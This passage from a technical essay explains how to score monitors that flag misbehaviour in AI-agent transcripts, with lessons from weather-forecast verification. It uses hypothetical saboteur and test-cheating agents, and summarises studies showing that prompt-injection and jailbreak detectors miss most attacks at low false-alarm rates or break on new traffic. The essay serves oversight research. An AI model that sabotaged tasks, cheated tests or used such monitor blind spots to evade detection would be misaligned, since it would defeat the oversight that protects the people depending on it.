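Without either condition, ranking items by their true probabilities can give a lower expected AUROC than another order. Byrne's counterexample has four items and three possible outcomes. With probability 1/2, items 1 and 2 are both positive. With probability 7/16 only item 3 is positive, and with probability 1/16 only item 4 is. The items' individual probabilities of being positive are therefore 1/2, 1/2, 7/16 and 1/16.

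| Order, highest first | Items 1 and 2 positive | Only item 3 positive | Only item 4 positive | Expected AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: 1 and 2 tied, then 3, then 4 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 31/48 |
| False: 3, then 1 and 2 tied, then 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 33/48 |

The false order scores higher because AUROC divides by the number of positives. Items 1 and 2 are only ever positive together, so each counts for half, while item 3 is only ever positive alone, so it counts in full.

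Something similar could happen with AI agents, since all the transcripts in a batch may come from one agent with one hidden goal. Suppose an agent produces 10 transcripts of database edits and 10 of test edits. The agent has a 10% chance of being a saboteur, which misbehaves in all ten database transcripts, a 50% chance of being a cheat, which misbehaves in one test transcript chosen at random, and a 40% chance of being innocent. Each database transcript then has a 10% chance of containing misbehaviour and each test transcript has a 5% chance, so an honest monitor ranks the database transcripts higher. Its AUROC is 1 if the agent is a saboteur but only 0.24 if it is a cheat. Counting innocent batches as 0.5, its average is 0.42, which is worse than guessing. A monitor that ranks the test transcripts higher averages 0.58.

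Pooling the transcripts before computing AUROC fixes this. With a thousand such agents, the number of misbehaving transcripts varies little relative to its size, and the honest order gets an AUROC of about 0.59, compared with 0.41 for the false one. The risk is therefore greatest when an evaluator computes AUROC separately for each agent or task and averages the results. But pooling makes the result depend on the mix of tasks. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) reports 66 comparisons between uncertainty scores in which one score had the higher AUROC within all four tasks but the lower AUROC on some mixture of them.

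Another remedy is to use the Mann–Whitney U, which counts the correctly ordered pairs without dividing by n₁n₀. Byrne proves that the true order always has the highest expected count, no matter how the outcomes depend on one another. In the example with one agent, the honest order has 12.25 correctly ordered pairs on average, and the false order has 7.25.

Byrne also shows that the true order still scores best under AUROC when outcomes are dependent, provided that some hidden factor explains all the dependence and the order of the risks is the same whatever that factor is. For example, an agent's secret hostility might make all of its transcripts riskier without changing which ones are the most suspicious. AUROC can fail when the order of the risks depends on the agent's intentions. Byrne calls the dependence in the published examples "quite extreme", and in the more realistic of them, with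 100 outcomes and two candidate models of the world, the true order loses by only 0.496 to 0.504. Prati and Johari likewise conclude that AUROC need not be proper, but for a large pooled test this matters much less than AUROC's insensitivity to the size of the scores.

Byrne points out that a monitor that receives feedback can earn an AUROC of 1 with no information about the transcript it is scoring. If it learns whether each transcript contained misbehaviour before it scores the next, it can score every new transcript above all the past innocent ones and below all the past misbehaving ones. The two classes then stay perfectly separated, whichever one the new transcript belongs to. An AUROC computed over a deployed monitor's history is therefore meaningful only if reviewers' findings couldn't reach the monitor.

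### Whose costs does AUROC count?

AUROC is popular in large part because nobody has to choose a threshold or say how bad a missed case is. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argued that AUROC has these choices built in, and that they differ for each classifier.

Earlier sections used c for the cost of a review divided by the cost of a missed case. For each c there is a best threshold and a smallest achievable loss, and averaging this loss over many values of c gives a single measure of a monitor. Hand showed that AUROC is such an average in disguise. To get it, recalibrate the monitor's scores and then draw c at random from those scores. With π as the base rate, the average avoidable loss per transcript is

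2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC).

For the honest monitor this comes to 0.00134 missed cases per transcript. The weights behind this figure come from the monitor's own scores. It gives 90% of transcripts a score of 0.001, so 90% of the weight goes to c = 0.001, where one missed case is as bad as 1,000 reviews. The red-flag monitor, which recognises only group C, gives 99% of transcripts a score of 0.0045, so AUROC puts almost all the weight for that monitor at c = 0.0045, where one missed case is as bad as 220 reviews. But the harm from a missed case of sabotage doesn't depend on which monitor missed it. Hand compares the procedure to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights.

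AUROC doesn't depend on how bad a missed case is, so choosing by it can lead a team to the wrong monitor. The screening monitor, which recognises only group A, has an AUROC of 0.909, compared with 0.773 for the red-flag monitor. The screening monitor is better if a missed case is as bad as 50 reviews, but if a missed case is only as bad as 10 reviews, the red-flag monitor is better, with a total loss of 550 compared with 1,000.

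Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the problem comes from Hand's assumption that people always choose the best threshold for their costs. They drop it. Suppose instead that someone picks an example at random, uses its score as the threshold, and faces costs drawn evenly from the whole range, independently of the threshold. If both classes count equally, the expected loss is

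(1 − AUROC)/2 + 1/4.

This formula depends on the classifier only through its AUROC, so the comparison is fair. They also point out that nobody disputes that AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative.

The reply is mathematically sound, but it assumes a strange way of choosing thresholds. Even a perfect monitor has an expected loss of 1/4 in this formula, purely because the thresholds are badly placed. The honest monitor's expected loss is 0.284, of which only 0.034 comes from its ranking. A team that sets its threshold with any care is closer to Hand's assumption than to this one. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) develops the wider point that a metric's meaning as an expected loss depends on how people choose their thresholds.

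Hand's proposed replacement, the H measure, uses the same distribution of c for all classifiers. The default is a hump centred on 0.5, which Flach and colleagues call arbitrary. It is a poor default for rare misbehaviour because only 0.7% of its weight falls on values of c between 0.01 and 0.05, where a miss is as bad as 20 to 100 reviews. The Brier score puts 4% of its weight there. Hand does say that researchers with a view about how bad each type of error is should use their own distribution. H also ignores miscalibration, unlike the bounded Brier score, because it is calculated using the best threshold at every c.

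There is one setting in which AUROC's weights are the same for every monitor. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...*, consider a team that can investigate only a fixed share of cases and always takes the ones with the highest scores. If every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the average detection rate is

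π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC.

The honest monitor's average is 0.928, but nine tenths of the average comes from teams that read more than 10% of all transcripts. Hand and Anagnostopoulos think such an even spread is seldom if ever appropriate. A team that knows it can read about 1% of its transcripts should measure detection at that level. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* traces ranking metrics partly to information retrieval, where the number of results per page is fixed, and finds them poorly suited to uses that need thresholds and calibrated scores.

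### Spending a fixed budget of false alarms

Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate measures performance at one point on the ROC curve. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the monitor flags, say, 1% of transcripts without misbehaviour, then reports the share of transcripts with misbehaviour that it flags.

The main argument for measuring detection at a fixed low false-alarm rate came from research on privacy attacks, and it carries over to monitors. A monitor that recognises 20% of sabotage cases with certainty and guesses at random about everything else has an AUROC of 0.6. So does a monitor whose scores for sabotage and innocent cases follow the same normal distribution, except that the sabotage scores are shifted slightly upward. If only one innocent transcript in a thousand may raise an alarm, the first monitor catches 20% of the sabotage and the second catches 0.3%. *Beyond AUROC*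 (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) cites Carlini and colleagues, who argued that AUROC hides such differences by averaging over false-alarm rates that nobody would accept. They recommended reporting detection at low false-alarm rates instead. Drawing the ROC curve with logarithmic axes also helps, because on an ordinary plot everything below a 1% false-alarm rate occupies a hundredth of the width.

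In the running example, a 1% budget allows 99 false alarms. Flagging group C uses 45 of them and catches 55% of the misbehaviour. Adding group B would bring the total to 909 false alarms, so the threshold has to stay above group B's score, and more than half of the budget goes unused. Flagging a random sixteenth of group B would use the rest of the budget and raise detection to 57%.

Monitors that give whole-number scores often raise fewer false alarms than the limit allows. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), a language model scored harmfulness from 0 to 100. With the limit set at 1%, it flagged 23 of 3,846 harmless traces (0.6%), while another monitor flagged 38, almost exactly 1%. Comparing only their detection rates would put the language model at a disadvantage, because it raised fewer false alarms.

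Fixing the false-alarm rate removes the incentive to exaggerate that comes with a fixed score threshold, because inflating the scores of innocent transcripts also raises the threshold. Honestly ranking transcripts from highest to lowest true probability of misbehaviour catches the most misbehaviour for a given number of false alarms. Flagging group C yields 1.2 correct alarms per false alarm, while flagging group B yields one correct alarm per 24 false alarms.

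But many other reports do just as well, and some of them are much less useful. The table shows the budget without random flagging. The last column gives the total loss, measured in reviews, if a missed case is as bad as 50 reviews and the team chooses the best threshold.

| Monitor | AUROC | Detection at 1% | Detection at 10% | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.932 | 55% | 91% | 1,450 |
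| Inflated | 0.932 | 55% | 91% | 1,450 |
| Screening | 0.909 | 0% | 91% | 1,450 |
| Red-flag | 0.773 | 55% | 55% | 2,350 |
| Reversed | 0.613 | 55% | 55% | 2,350 |
| Constant | 0.500 | 0% | 0% | 5,000 |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the honest monitor ties with the reversed one. The metric depends only on which transcripts are above the threshold, so ranking the rest correctly doesn't improve a monitor's score. The screening monitor scores 0%, although it is as useful to this team as the honest one. Despite its faults, AUROC ranks the monitors correctly here, as does detection at a 10% false-alarm rate.

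The 1% budget fails because it doesn't reflect how bad a miss is compared with a review. If a miss is as bad as 50 reviews, the team should read group B and accept a false-alarm rate of 9.2%. Stopping at group C makes sense only if a miss is equivalent to fewer than 25 reviews. Setting a false-alarm budget therefore implies a judgement about how misses compare with reviews, even if nobody intended one. Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate is a reasonable metric when the number of reviewers sets the limit, but a budget copied from another paper may favour the wrong monitor.

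### How a high AUROC can go with no detection

Suppose a monitor scores every misbehaving transcript above 92% of the innocent ones and below the other 8%. Its AUROC is 0.92. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold lies among the scores of that top 8%, so the monitor catches no misbehaviour. In general, a monitor with any AUROC up to 0.95 can have a detection rate of zero at a 5% false-alarm rate. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the same is true of any AUROC up to 0.99.

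*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a real example similar to this one. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model, working on tasks from AgentDojo, which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in tool results. Just after the agent read such an instruction, the monitors had to predict whether the agent would carry it out. Gao ran each case ten times, set the thresholds on separate cases, and used the test cases only once.

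A probe that averaged the model's activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92. At the 5% false-alarm setting, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had carried out the instruction at least once, so its true detection rate at that setting is unlikely to be above about 9%. At the 10% setting, it caught four. The two measures use slightly different units, since the AUROC compares single attempts and the detection rate counts whole cases. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases in advance, and so labels the test as having insufficient support.

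Other results in the paper are better. For recognising high-stakes conversations, a monitor that combined activations with text had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of cases at a 5% false-alarm rate, against 38% for one that used text alone. For predicting when a model would refuse a request, the combined monitor had an AUROC of 0.935 and caught 72%. These two AUROCs and the earlier one are within 0.04 of each other, but the detection rates were 64%, 72% and zero, differences that could not have been inferred from the AUROCs.

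Choosing a monitor by AUROC can reduce detection at a fixed false-alarm rate. Gao retrained the refusal monitor to focus on false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. This evidence is only suggestive, because Gao had already looked at the test results, and a similar attempt at 5% reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

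### How many innocent cases a threshold needs

A threshold that produces 5% false alarms in a sample may produce more in use, by chance. Gao therefore requires 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is within the budget, which sets a minimum sample size.

The strictest threshold a sample can justify is the highest score among its innocent cases, with an alarm for anything above it. This threshold is too low if none of the sampled cases comes from the top 5% of the innocent distribution. For m independent cases, the probability of that is 0.95 to the power m. It has to be at most 0.05, so

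m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4,

which means at least 59 cases. A 10% budget needs 29. By the same formula, a 1% budget needs 299 and a 0.1% budget 2,995.

The minimum of 59 innocent cases gives a very cautious threshold. Flagging only scores above the highest of the 59 produces an average false-alarm rate of 1/60, or 1.7%, which leaves much of the false-alarm budget unused and lowers detection. With 100 innocent cases, Gao could set the threshold at the second-highest score for the 5% budget and at the fifth-highest for the 10% budget.

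The innocent cases used to set the threshold have to be independent, so repeated runs of one task don't count as separate cases. In Gao's test with an agent operating business software in a browser, a probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but there were only 23 independent innocent task templates for setting the threshold. That was too few even for a 10% false-alarm budget, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Its false-alarm rate of zero was therefore not evidence of success.

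The budget also needs a unit. A monitor that checks an agent after every step has many chances to raise a false alarm during one task. If each step has a 5% false-alarm rate and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten steps is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

If each step has a 5% false-alarm rate and false alarms are independent, a 20-step task has a 64% chance of at least one. If the same tasks cause the false alarms at every step, the rate per task can stay as low as 5%. In the worst case, it reaches 50% over ten steps. The rate per step therefore doesn't determine the rate per task, and neither does an AUROC computed over steps. To keep the rate per task within 5% over ten independent steps, each step would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%.

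A team that worries more about missed cases can guarantee a limit on the missed-detection rate instead. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) sets thresholds this way, which leaves the false-alarm rate uncontrolled and possibly high. This is harder for agent misbehaviour because the calibration sample must consist of misbehaving transcripts. By the reasoning above, being 95% confident of missing no more than 5% would take 59 independent cases of misbehaviour, and few developers have that many real ones.

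### Budgets that break on new traffic

All such guarantees assume that the innocent cases in use resemble those in the sample, and in Gao's AgentDojo test they evidently didn't. Three other monitors had thresholds certified to keep the false-alarm rate within 10%, but the rate was 18.7% for one and 20% for the other two. Gao calculates that if the cases had been alike, the monitor with the 18.7% rate would have raised that many false alarms by chance in only about one test in 570.

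*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails for agents, found a larger gap. Its thresholds raised no alarms on 192 harmless calibration replies from each of two models, which would put the false-alarm rate for further replies of the same kind below 1.6% with 95% confidence. On new task templates and source formats, the guardrail flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's. For the first model, the stricter threshold also cut detection from 11 of 19 cases to 1.

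Tehabsim and colleagues studied the problem systematically, but in detectors of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) rather than monitors of agents. They tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals and one that measures how unusual the text is, each on four chat models and twelve families of attack. They set thresholds to give a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users.

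The false-alarm rate of the MTK detector on one collection of real prompts ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the chat model. On another collection, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had rates above 5%. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain rates of up to about 9%, but most combinations exceeded that. Calibrating on 200 real prompts instead gave a much better threshold, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number.

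Setting the thresholds on real prompts brought false alarms back to around 5% and revealed that detectors missed many attacks. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for a family of attacks that add an optimised string to the prompt, but it caught only 11% of them. On Llama-3, it had an AUROC of 0.918 and caught 0.2%. When false alarms were limited to 1%, no detector based on internal signals caught more than 42% of attacks on average across the families, although their average AUROCs went as high as 0.962.

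The 11% figure also shows the risk of relying on a single point of the curve. MTK caught 11% of these attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% but all of them at 7.6%, because their scores were bunched just below the threshold used at 5.4%. The detector would therefore look almost useless against this family in a report at 5% and perfect in one at 8%. Giving the detection rate at several false-alarm rates, or showing the low end of the curve, avoids this problem.

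A fixed-rate metric can even favour a threshold that exceeds the intended false-alarm rate if the evaluator doesn't check false alarms on realistic traffic. A simple linear probe on Llama-2 caught 95% of attacks on average when its threshold was set on curated prompts, and 71% when it was set on real prompts. Both thresholds were meant to produce 5% false alarms, but on real prompts the first produced 19.8% and the second 4.0%.

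## How weather services check their forecasts

Weather services have scored forecasts of rare events for much longer than AI developers have. The first public dispute about how to do it began in 1884, when J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published results from an experiment in forecasting tornadoes.

### Finley's tornadoes

From March to May that year, Finley judged conditions in each of 18 districts favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually twice a day. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, sets out the results:

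| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast: no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported the percentage of correct forecasts, which comes to 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that anyone could have scored 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time. Of Finley's 100 tornado forecasts, 28 were right and 72 were wrong, so changing them all to "no tornado" would have added 44 correct forecasts.

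Accuracy is misleading for monitors in the same way. In the running example, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right about 99.0% of transcripts. The honest monitor is right about only 90.8% if it flags groups B and C, even though flagging them gives the lowest total loss when a missed case is as bad as 50 reviews.

Within six months, Gilbert, the philosopher Charles Peirce and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle had all proposed replacements. Gilbert first left out the easy, correct forecasts of no tornado and divided the 28 hits by the number of occasions with a tornado, a tornado forecast or both, to get 0.228. A second version also subtracted the 1.8 hits expected from random guessing, giving 0.216. Peirce subtracted the false-alarm rate from the detection rate, 54.9% − 2.6%, to get 0.523. Doolittle's formula gave 0.142. Doolittle later wrote that correcting Finley's overall percentage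 for chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent", because the corrected figure still mixed two very different kinds of forecast.

Peirce's measure implicitly sets how much a hit matters relative to a false alarm. One more hit adds 1/51 to it and one more false alarm subtracts 1/2,752, so a hit counts as much as about 54 false alarms. That ratio reflects how rare tornadoes were, not how much damage they did. *Finley Tornados*, a worked example from the Australian research centre CAWCR, notes that the measure approaches the detection rate when events are rare. Peirce dealt with costs separately, in a formula for the average profit per forecast.

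Finley's table also illustrates the difference between the false alarm ratio and the false-alarm rate, which are easily confused. Meteorologists use "false alarm ratio" for the share of alarms that are wrong, which for Finley was 72 in 100. This equals 1 minus precision. The false-alarm rate is the share of occasions without a tornado that raised an alarm, which was 72 in 2,752, or 2.6%. A 10% limit on the ratio is therefore very different from a 10% limit on the rate. The honest monitor can flag groups B and C with a false-alarm rate of 9.2%, but to keep its false alarm ratio below 10% it would have to flag nothing, since even in group C 45% of the alarms are wrong.

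### From hedging to three kinds of goodness

Probability forecasts let a forecaster express doubt, but the score must make doing so worthwhile. Brier (1950) wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that a forecaster may be tempted to let the scoring system "do the forecasting for him", because it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather.

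Brier tested the squared-error score on ten real forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The original score adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice the modern ones. On the modern scale, the forecasts scored 0.095, always saying 30% would have scored 0.21, and always saying 20% would have scored 0.22. Since nobody knows the frequency of rain in advance, Brier advised forecasters with no skill to use the long-run record for the place and season, which meteorologists call climatology.

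The US Weather Bureau then used the score for several months on experimental rain forecasts. Some forecasters disliked the score. Brier thought they either misunderstood it or felt "disillusionment" at how rarely they could predict rain with confidence. In a series of 85 forecasts, it rained only half the time when the forecaster gave a probability of 80% or more.

*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) separates three kinds of goodness. Consistency, which earlier sections called honesty, is the match between the forecast and the forecaster's own judgement. Quality is the match between the forecast and what happened, and value is the benefit to people who use the forecast to make decisions. Outsiders can't observe consistency directly because they don't see the forecaster's judgement. A proper score encourages consistency indirectly, by removing the reason for the forecast to differ from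 that judgement.

Murphy shows by example that a loss of consistency affects both quality and value. But better quality does not necessarily mean more value when a single number is used to measure overall quality. For example, the red-flag monitor had a better Brier score than the screening monitor, but using it cost 60% more.

Even a plain yes-or-no forecast can be inconsistent with what the forecaster believes. The meteorologist Laurie Wilson argues that such a forecast is almost always a hedge, since the forecaster rarely feels certain. Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes Murphy as calling the neglect of uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency".

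This kind of inconsistency did great harm in Grand Forks, North Dakota, in April 1997. *The weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012) reproduces the forecaster and writer Nate Silver's account. The National Weather Service predicted that the Red River would crest at 49 feet, and the city's levees could hold back 52 feet. The Service's past errors implied about a 35% chance that the water would top the levees, but it gave the public only the 49-foot prediction. Its forecasters later said they had feared that people would lose confidence in the forecast if it included uncertainty. The river reached 54 feet, and the flood damaged or destroyed more than three quarters of the city's homes.

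### What a modern check includes

Meteorologists now match the method of checking to the type of forecast. The online guide of the World Meteorological Organization's Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research lists separate methods for yes-or-no forecasts (such as whether there will be fog), quantities (such as maximum temperature) and probabilities.

Gilbert's first measure is still used as the threat score. The US Weather Prediction Center applies it to maps of rainfall above a chosen amount, as WPC's *Threat Score and Bias Computation* explains. The score is the area where such rain was both forecast and observed, divided by the total area where it was forecast, observed or both. The Center also computes the bias, which is the forecast area divided by the observed area. Finley's bias, counting occasions instead of area, was 100/51, so he forecast tornadoes about twice as often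 as they occurred.

In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) checked almost 13 million forecasts of the probability of rain against two years of observations at 734 US stations. The forecasts came from the National Weather Service and two companies, the Weather Channel and CustomWeather. They reported the average forecast minus the frequency of rain, the Brier score, its reliability and resolution terms, and the skill score relative to the frequency of rain in the sample. They also separated the results by season and by nine climate regions, because pooling places with different climates can be misleading.

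Their reliability diagrams have a band around the diagonal to show chance variation, and a "no skill" line halfway between the diagonal and the horizontal line at the base rate. The no-skill line follows from the decomposition of the Brier score. A group of forecasts with forecast probability r and observed frequency m improves on the base rate π only if its contribution to resolution, (m − π)², is larger than its reliability penalty, (r − m)². The observed frequency must therefore be closer to the forecast than to the base rate.

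For next-day forecasts in the warm half of the year, the Weather Channel's average forecast probability of rain was only 0.6 percentage points above the frequency of rain, while the National Weather Service's was 3.0 points below it. Yet the National Weather Service had the better skill score, 0.358 against 0.330, so the averages alone would not have identified the more skilful service. The comparison slightly favours the National Weather Service in western regions, where its forecasts covered a nearer period, but it also scored higher in the Northeast, where the periods matched. Its measured average may be low partly because its website did not display probabilities of 0% and rarely displayed 10%, and Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as 0%.

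### The wet bias

The Weather Channel's earlier forecasts had a much larger bias. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) covers 169,163 forecasts for 42 US locations over 14 months. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Same-day forecasts averaged 23.2%, but it rained only 18.0% of the time. The gap was 8.6 points from April to September and 2.9 points in the rest of the year. Same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated, so the bias was mostly at low probabilities, as it would be for a monitor.

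Silver blames commercial incentives for the bias. Viewers hardly notice when a forecast of rain is followed by a sunny day, but they get angry when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, told Silver that with an unbiased forecast "we'd probably be in trouble". Silver calls the bias deliberate in a passage from his book that Econlib quotes.

Bickel and Kim, who also worked with Rose, suggest a more mundane cause. The channel's forecasters edited the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the probabilities themselves. Software then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. Every probability up to 29% counted as dry, so the software seems to have treated low probabilities as nearly equivalent. This better explains why the low probabilities were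 imprecise than why they were too high. Both causes may have contributed.

A second story about incentives fits the data less well. Marginal Revolution's *What's the chance of rain?* (2012) quotes Silver's claim that commercial forecasters avoid 50% because it looks indecisive, and flip a coin to choose between 40% and 60%. The Weather Channel's forecasts for eight days ahead gave 50% only 95 times, but they gave 60% 4,082 times and 40% 1,255 times, whereas a fair coin would have produced roughly equal numbers. People rarely edited forecasts that far ahead, so these numbers came from the computer system. In same-day forecasts, which people did edit, 50% was more common than either 40% or 60%.

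Viewers who hate getting wet can already allow for that by carrying an umbrella even when the probability of rain is low, so the wet bias doesn't help them. If getting wet once is as bad as carrying an umbrella ten times, it makes sense to carry one when the chance of rain is above 10%. A viewer who trusts the 20% forecast carries an umbrella on all of 1,000 such days. Leaving it at home would mean getting wet 55 times, which is only as bad as carrying it 550 times. The dislike of getting wet is counted twice, in the forecast and in the viewer's threshold. A developer makes the same mistake by training a monitor to exaggerate the probability of sabotage because missing it is so harmful, and then setting a low threshold for review for the same reason.

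### A contest that rewarded false precision

*An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score used in the FluSight competitions* (Bracher, 2021) explains that the problem was in the official scoring formula of FluSight, the influenza forecasting contests of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whereas the Weather Channel's viewers never wrote down a scoring rule.

One task was to give a probability for each week in which the flu season might peak. The score was the logarithm of the total probability a team gave to the correct week and the weeks just before and after it, and higher scores were better. For the level of flu-like illness, teams gave probabilities in steps of 0.1 percentage points, and the score included five steps on either side of the correct one. The idea was to reward forecasts that were close enough to be useful.

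Suppose a forecaster thinks that weeks 3, 4 and 5 are equally likely and reports 1/3 for each. If the peak comes in week 4, all three probabilities count and the score is ln 1 = 0. If it comes in week 3 or 5, only two of them count and the score is ln(2/3) = −0.405. The expected score is −0.270. A forecaster who falsely claims to be certain of week 4 gets 0 in all three cases.

Bracher shows that the score equals the ordinary log score of a smeared-out version of the forecast, plus a constant. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting a forecast narrower than their real belief, chosen so that smearing brings it as close as possible to that belief. Bracher applied this strategy to forecasts that Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted for the 2016/17 season, without adding any information about influenza. The average score improved on all seven tasks, and for the level of illness one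 week ahead it rose from −0.30 to −0.19. Some of the altered forecasts consisted of isolated spikes, which would have been little use to health officials.

Bracher strongly doubts that any team did this on purpose. But teams often tune their methods on past seasons using the contest's own metric, which could produce the same distortion without anybody noticing. Bracher raised the objection in a 2019 letter. Reich and colleagues, who had noted that the score was improper, replied with a discussion of which scores are useful in public health. Bracher recommends ranking forecasts with the ordinary log score and reporting an easier measure alongside it.

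A monitor could face the same incentive if it had to identify the step where an agent misbehaved and got credit for neighbouring steps. If steps 3, 4 and 5 were equally likely, it would score best by assigning all its probability to step 4.

### Scores that treat all constant forecasts alike

Under an equitable score, always saying "no tornado" earns the same as always saying "tornado". Peirce's measure is equitable because both get 0. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, work out which forecasts such scores reward.

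With n₁ events and n₀ non-events, an alarm for a case with probability p raises Peirce's measure on average if p/n₁ is greater than (1 − p)/n₀, which is true when p is above the base rate. To maximise this measure, Finley should therefore have forecast a tornado whenever its probability was above 1.8%.

Suppose one agent misbehaves in 1% of its runs and another in 10%, and each produces a transcript with a 4% chance of containing misbehaviour. If an evaluator computes Peirce's measure separately for each agent, the highest-scoring monitor flags the safer agent's transcript and passes the more dangerous agent's, even though a reviewer would want to treat the two alike.

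Taggart and Loveday find the same pattern in rainfall forecasts. They imagine a weather system that crosses nine places and brings the same probabilities to each: 65% for any rain, 23% for more than 5 millimetres and 2.5% for more than 10. The forecaster has to give one amount for each place. Under one equitable score, the best forecast ranges from 11.6 millimetres in the driest climate to 0 in the wettest, although the expected rainfall is 2.9 millimetres everywhere. SEEPS, an equitable score widely used to test traditional and AI weather models, also favours forecasting heavy rain in the dry places and no rain in the wet ones.

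Some meteorologists have called SEEPS resistant to hedging. Taggart and Loveday point out that one version of this claim concerns relabelling forecasts after the outcomes are known, not what a forecaster gains by choosing a different forecast beforehand. They recommend dropping the description and stating which forecasts the score rewards.

They also qualify Jolliffe and Stephenson's result that a proper score can't be equitable. The result holds for smooth scores, but a score with a jump can have both properties. One example, for a yes-or-no event, is the threshold cost from the section on proper scoring rules, with the threshold c set to the base rate π. A constant report above π incurs a penalty of π on innocent cases, which are a fraction 1 − π of the total, and one below π incurs a penalty of 1 − π on misbehaving cases, which are a fraction π. Both therefore have an average penalty of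 π(1 − π). Like any single threshold cost, though, this score is not strictly proper.

### Judging only the disasters

After a severe storm, people ask whether forecasters predicted it. If people judge forecasters only after severe storms, forecasters do best by predicting one every time. Lerch and colleagues called this the forecaster's dilemma in 2017. Using a proper score doesn't prevent it, because the score becomes improper when it is applied only to cases chosen by their outcome.

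To see why, multiply the Brier penalty by w for misbehaving transcripts and leave it unchanged for innocent ones. The expected penalty is

w × p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²,

and it is lowest at

r = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

The best report is the true probability only if w = 1. As w grows, innocent transcripts matter less, and the best report approaches 1. In the running example, an evaluator who wanted the 100 misbehaving transcripts to count as much as the 9,900 innocent ones would set w to 99. This weight multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 99, as does raising the base rate from 1% to 50%, so the best reports would be almost exactly the inflated monitor's scores.

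Leaving out innocent transcripts altogether has an even stronger effect. The table adds an alarmist monitor, which gives every transcript a score of 1.

| Monitor | Brier score, all 10,000 transcripts | Brier score, 100 misbehaving transcripts only |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.0068 | 0.533 |
| Inflated | 0.0679 | 0.089 |
| Constant (0.01) | 0.0099 | 0.980 |
| Alarmist (1) | 0.9900 | 0 |

A company that checks only the scores its monitor gave to known incidents is using the last column. This check is still worth doing because it can reveal kinds of misbehaviour that the monitor doesn't recognise. But the company should also count how many other transcripts scored at least as high in the same period. A score of 0.80 for real sabotage is much less impressive if 1,000 transcripts scored 0.80 or more and 909 of them were innocent, as with the inflated monitor.

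Forecasters who care most about extremes can put the extra weight on the question instead of the outcome. For rainfall, let P(z) be the reported probability of more than z millimetres and y the amount that fell. A threshold-weighted score is

∫ w(z) [P(z) − 1(y > z)]² dz,

with large weights w(z) at high amounts of rain. For each z, the expression in brackets gives an ordinary Brier score, so the weighted total is proper. Dry days stay in the test, and a forecaster who keeps predicting floods pays for it on every one of them.

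The same method works for a monitor that estimates how serious the misbehaviour is. Suppose reviewers grade harm from 0 to 3, and the monitor gives the probability that a transcript reaches each level. An evaluator can compute a Brier score for each level over all transcripts and give the level 3 score ten times the weight of the others. A monitor that gives a harmless transcript a 90% chance of level 3 then receives a penalty of 10 × 0.81 = 8.1 at that level. For a monitor that gives only one probability of misbehaviour, the bounded Brier score similarly emphasises the relevant review thresholds and also keeps transcripts without misbehaviour in the test.

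### Where monitors differ from weather forecasts

Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* recounts that Murphy and Robert Winkler found probabilities of rain to be well calibrated, whereas Philip Tetlock found that foreign-policy experts were generally overconfident. Weather forecasters learn the outcome every day, but that can't fully explain the difference. Television forecasters in Kansas City could see the outcomes too, yet in a study Silver cites, it stayed dry a third of the time when they announced a 100% chance of rain. Forecasters seem to need a reason to care about calibration as well as the chance to learn.

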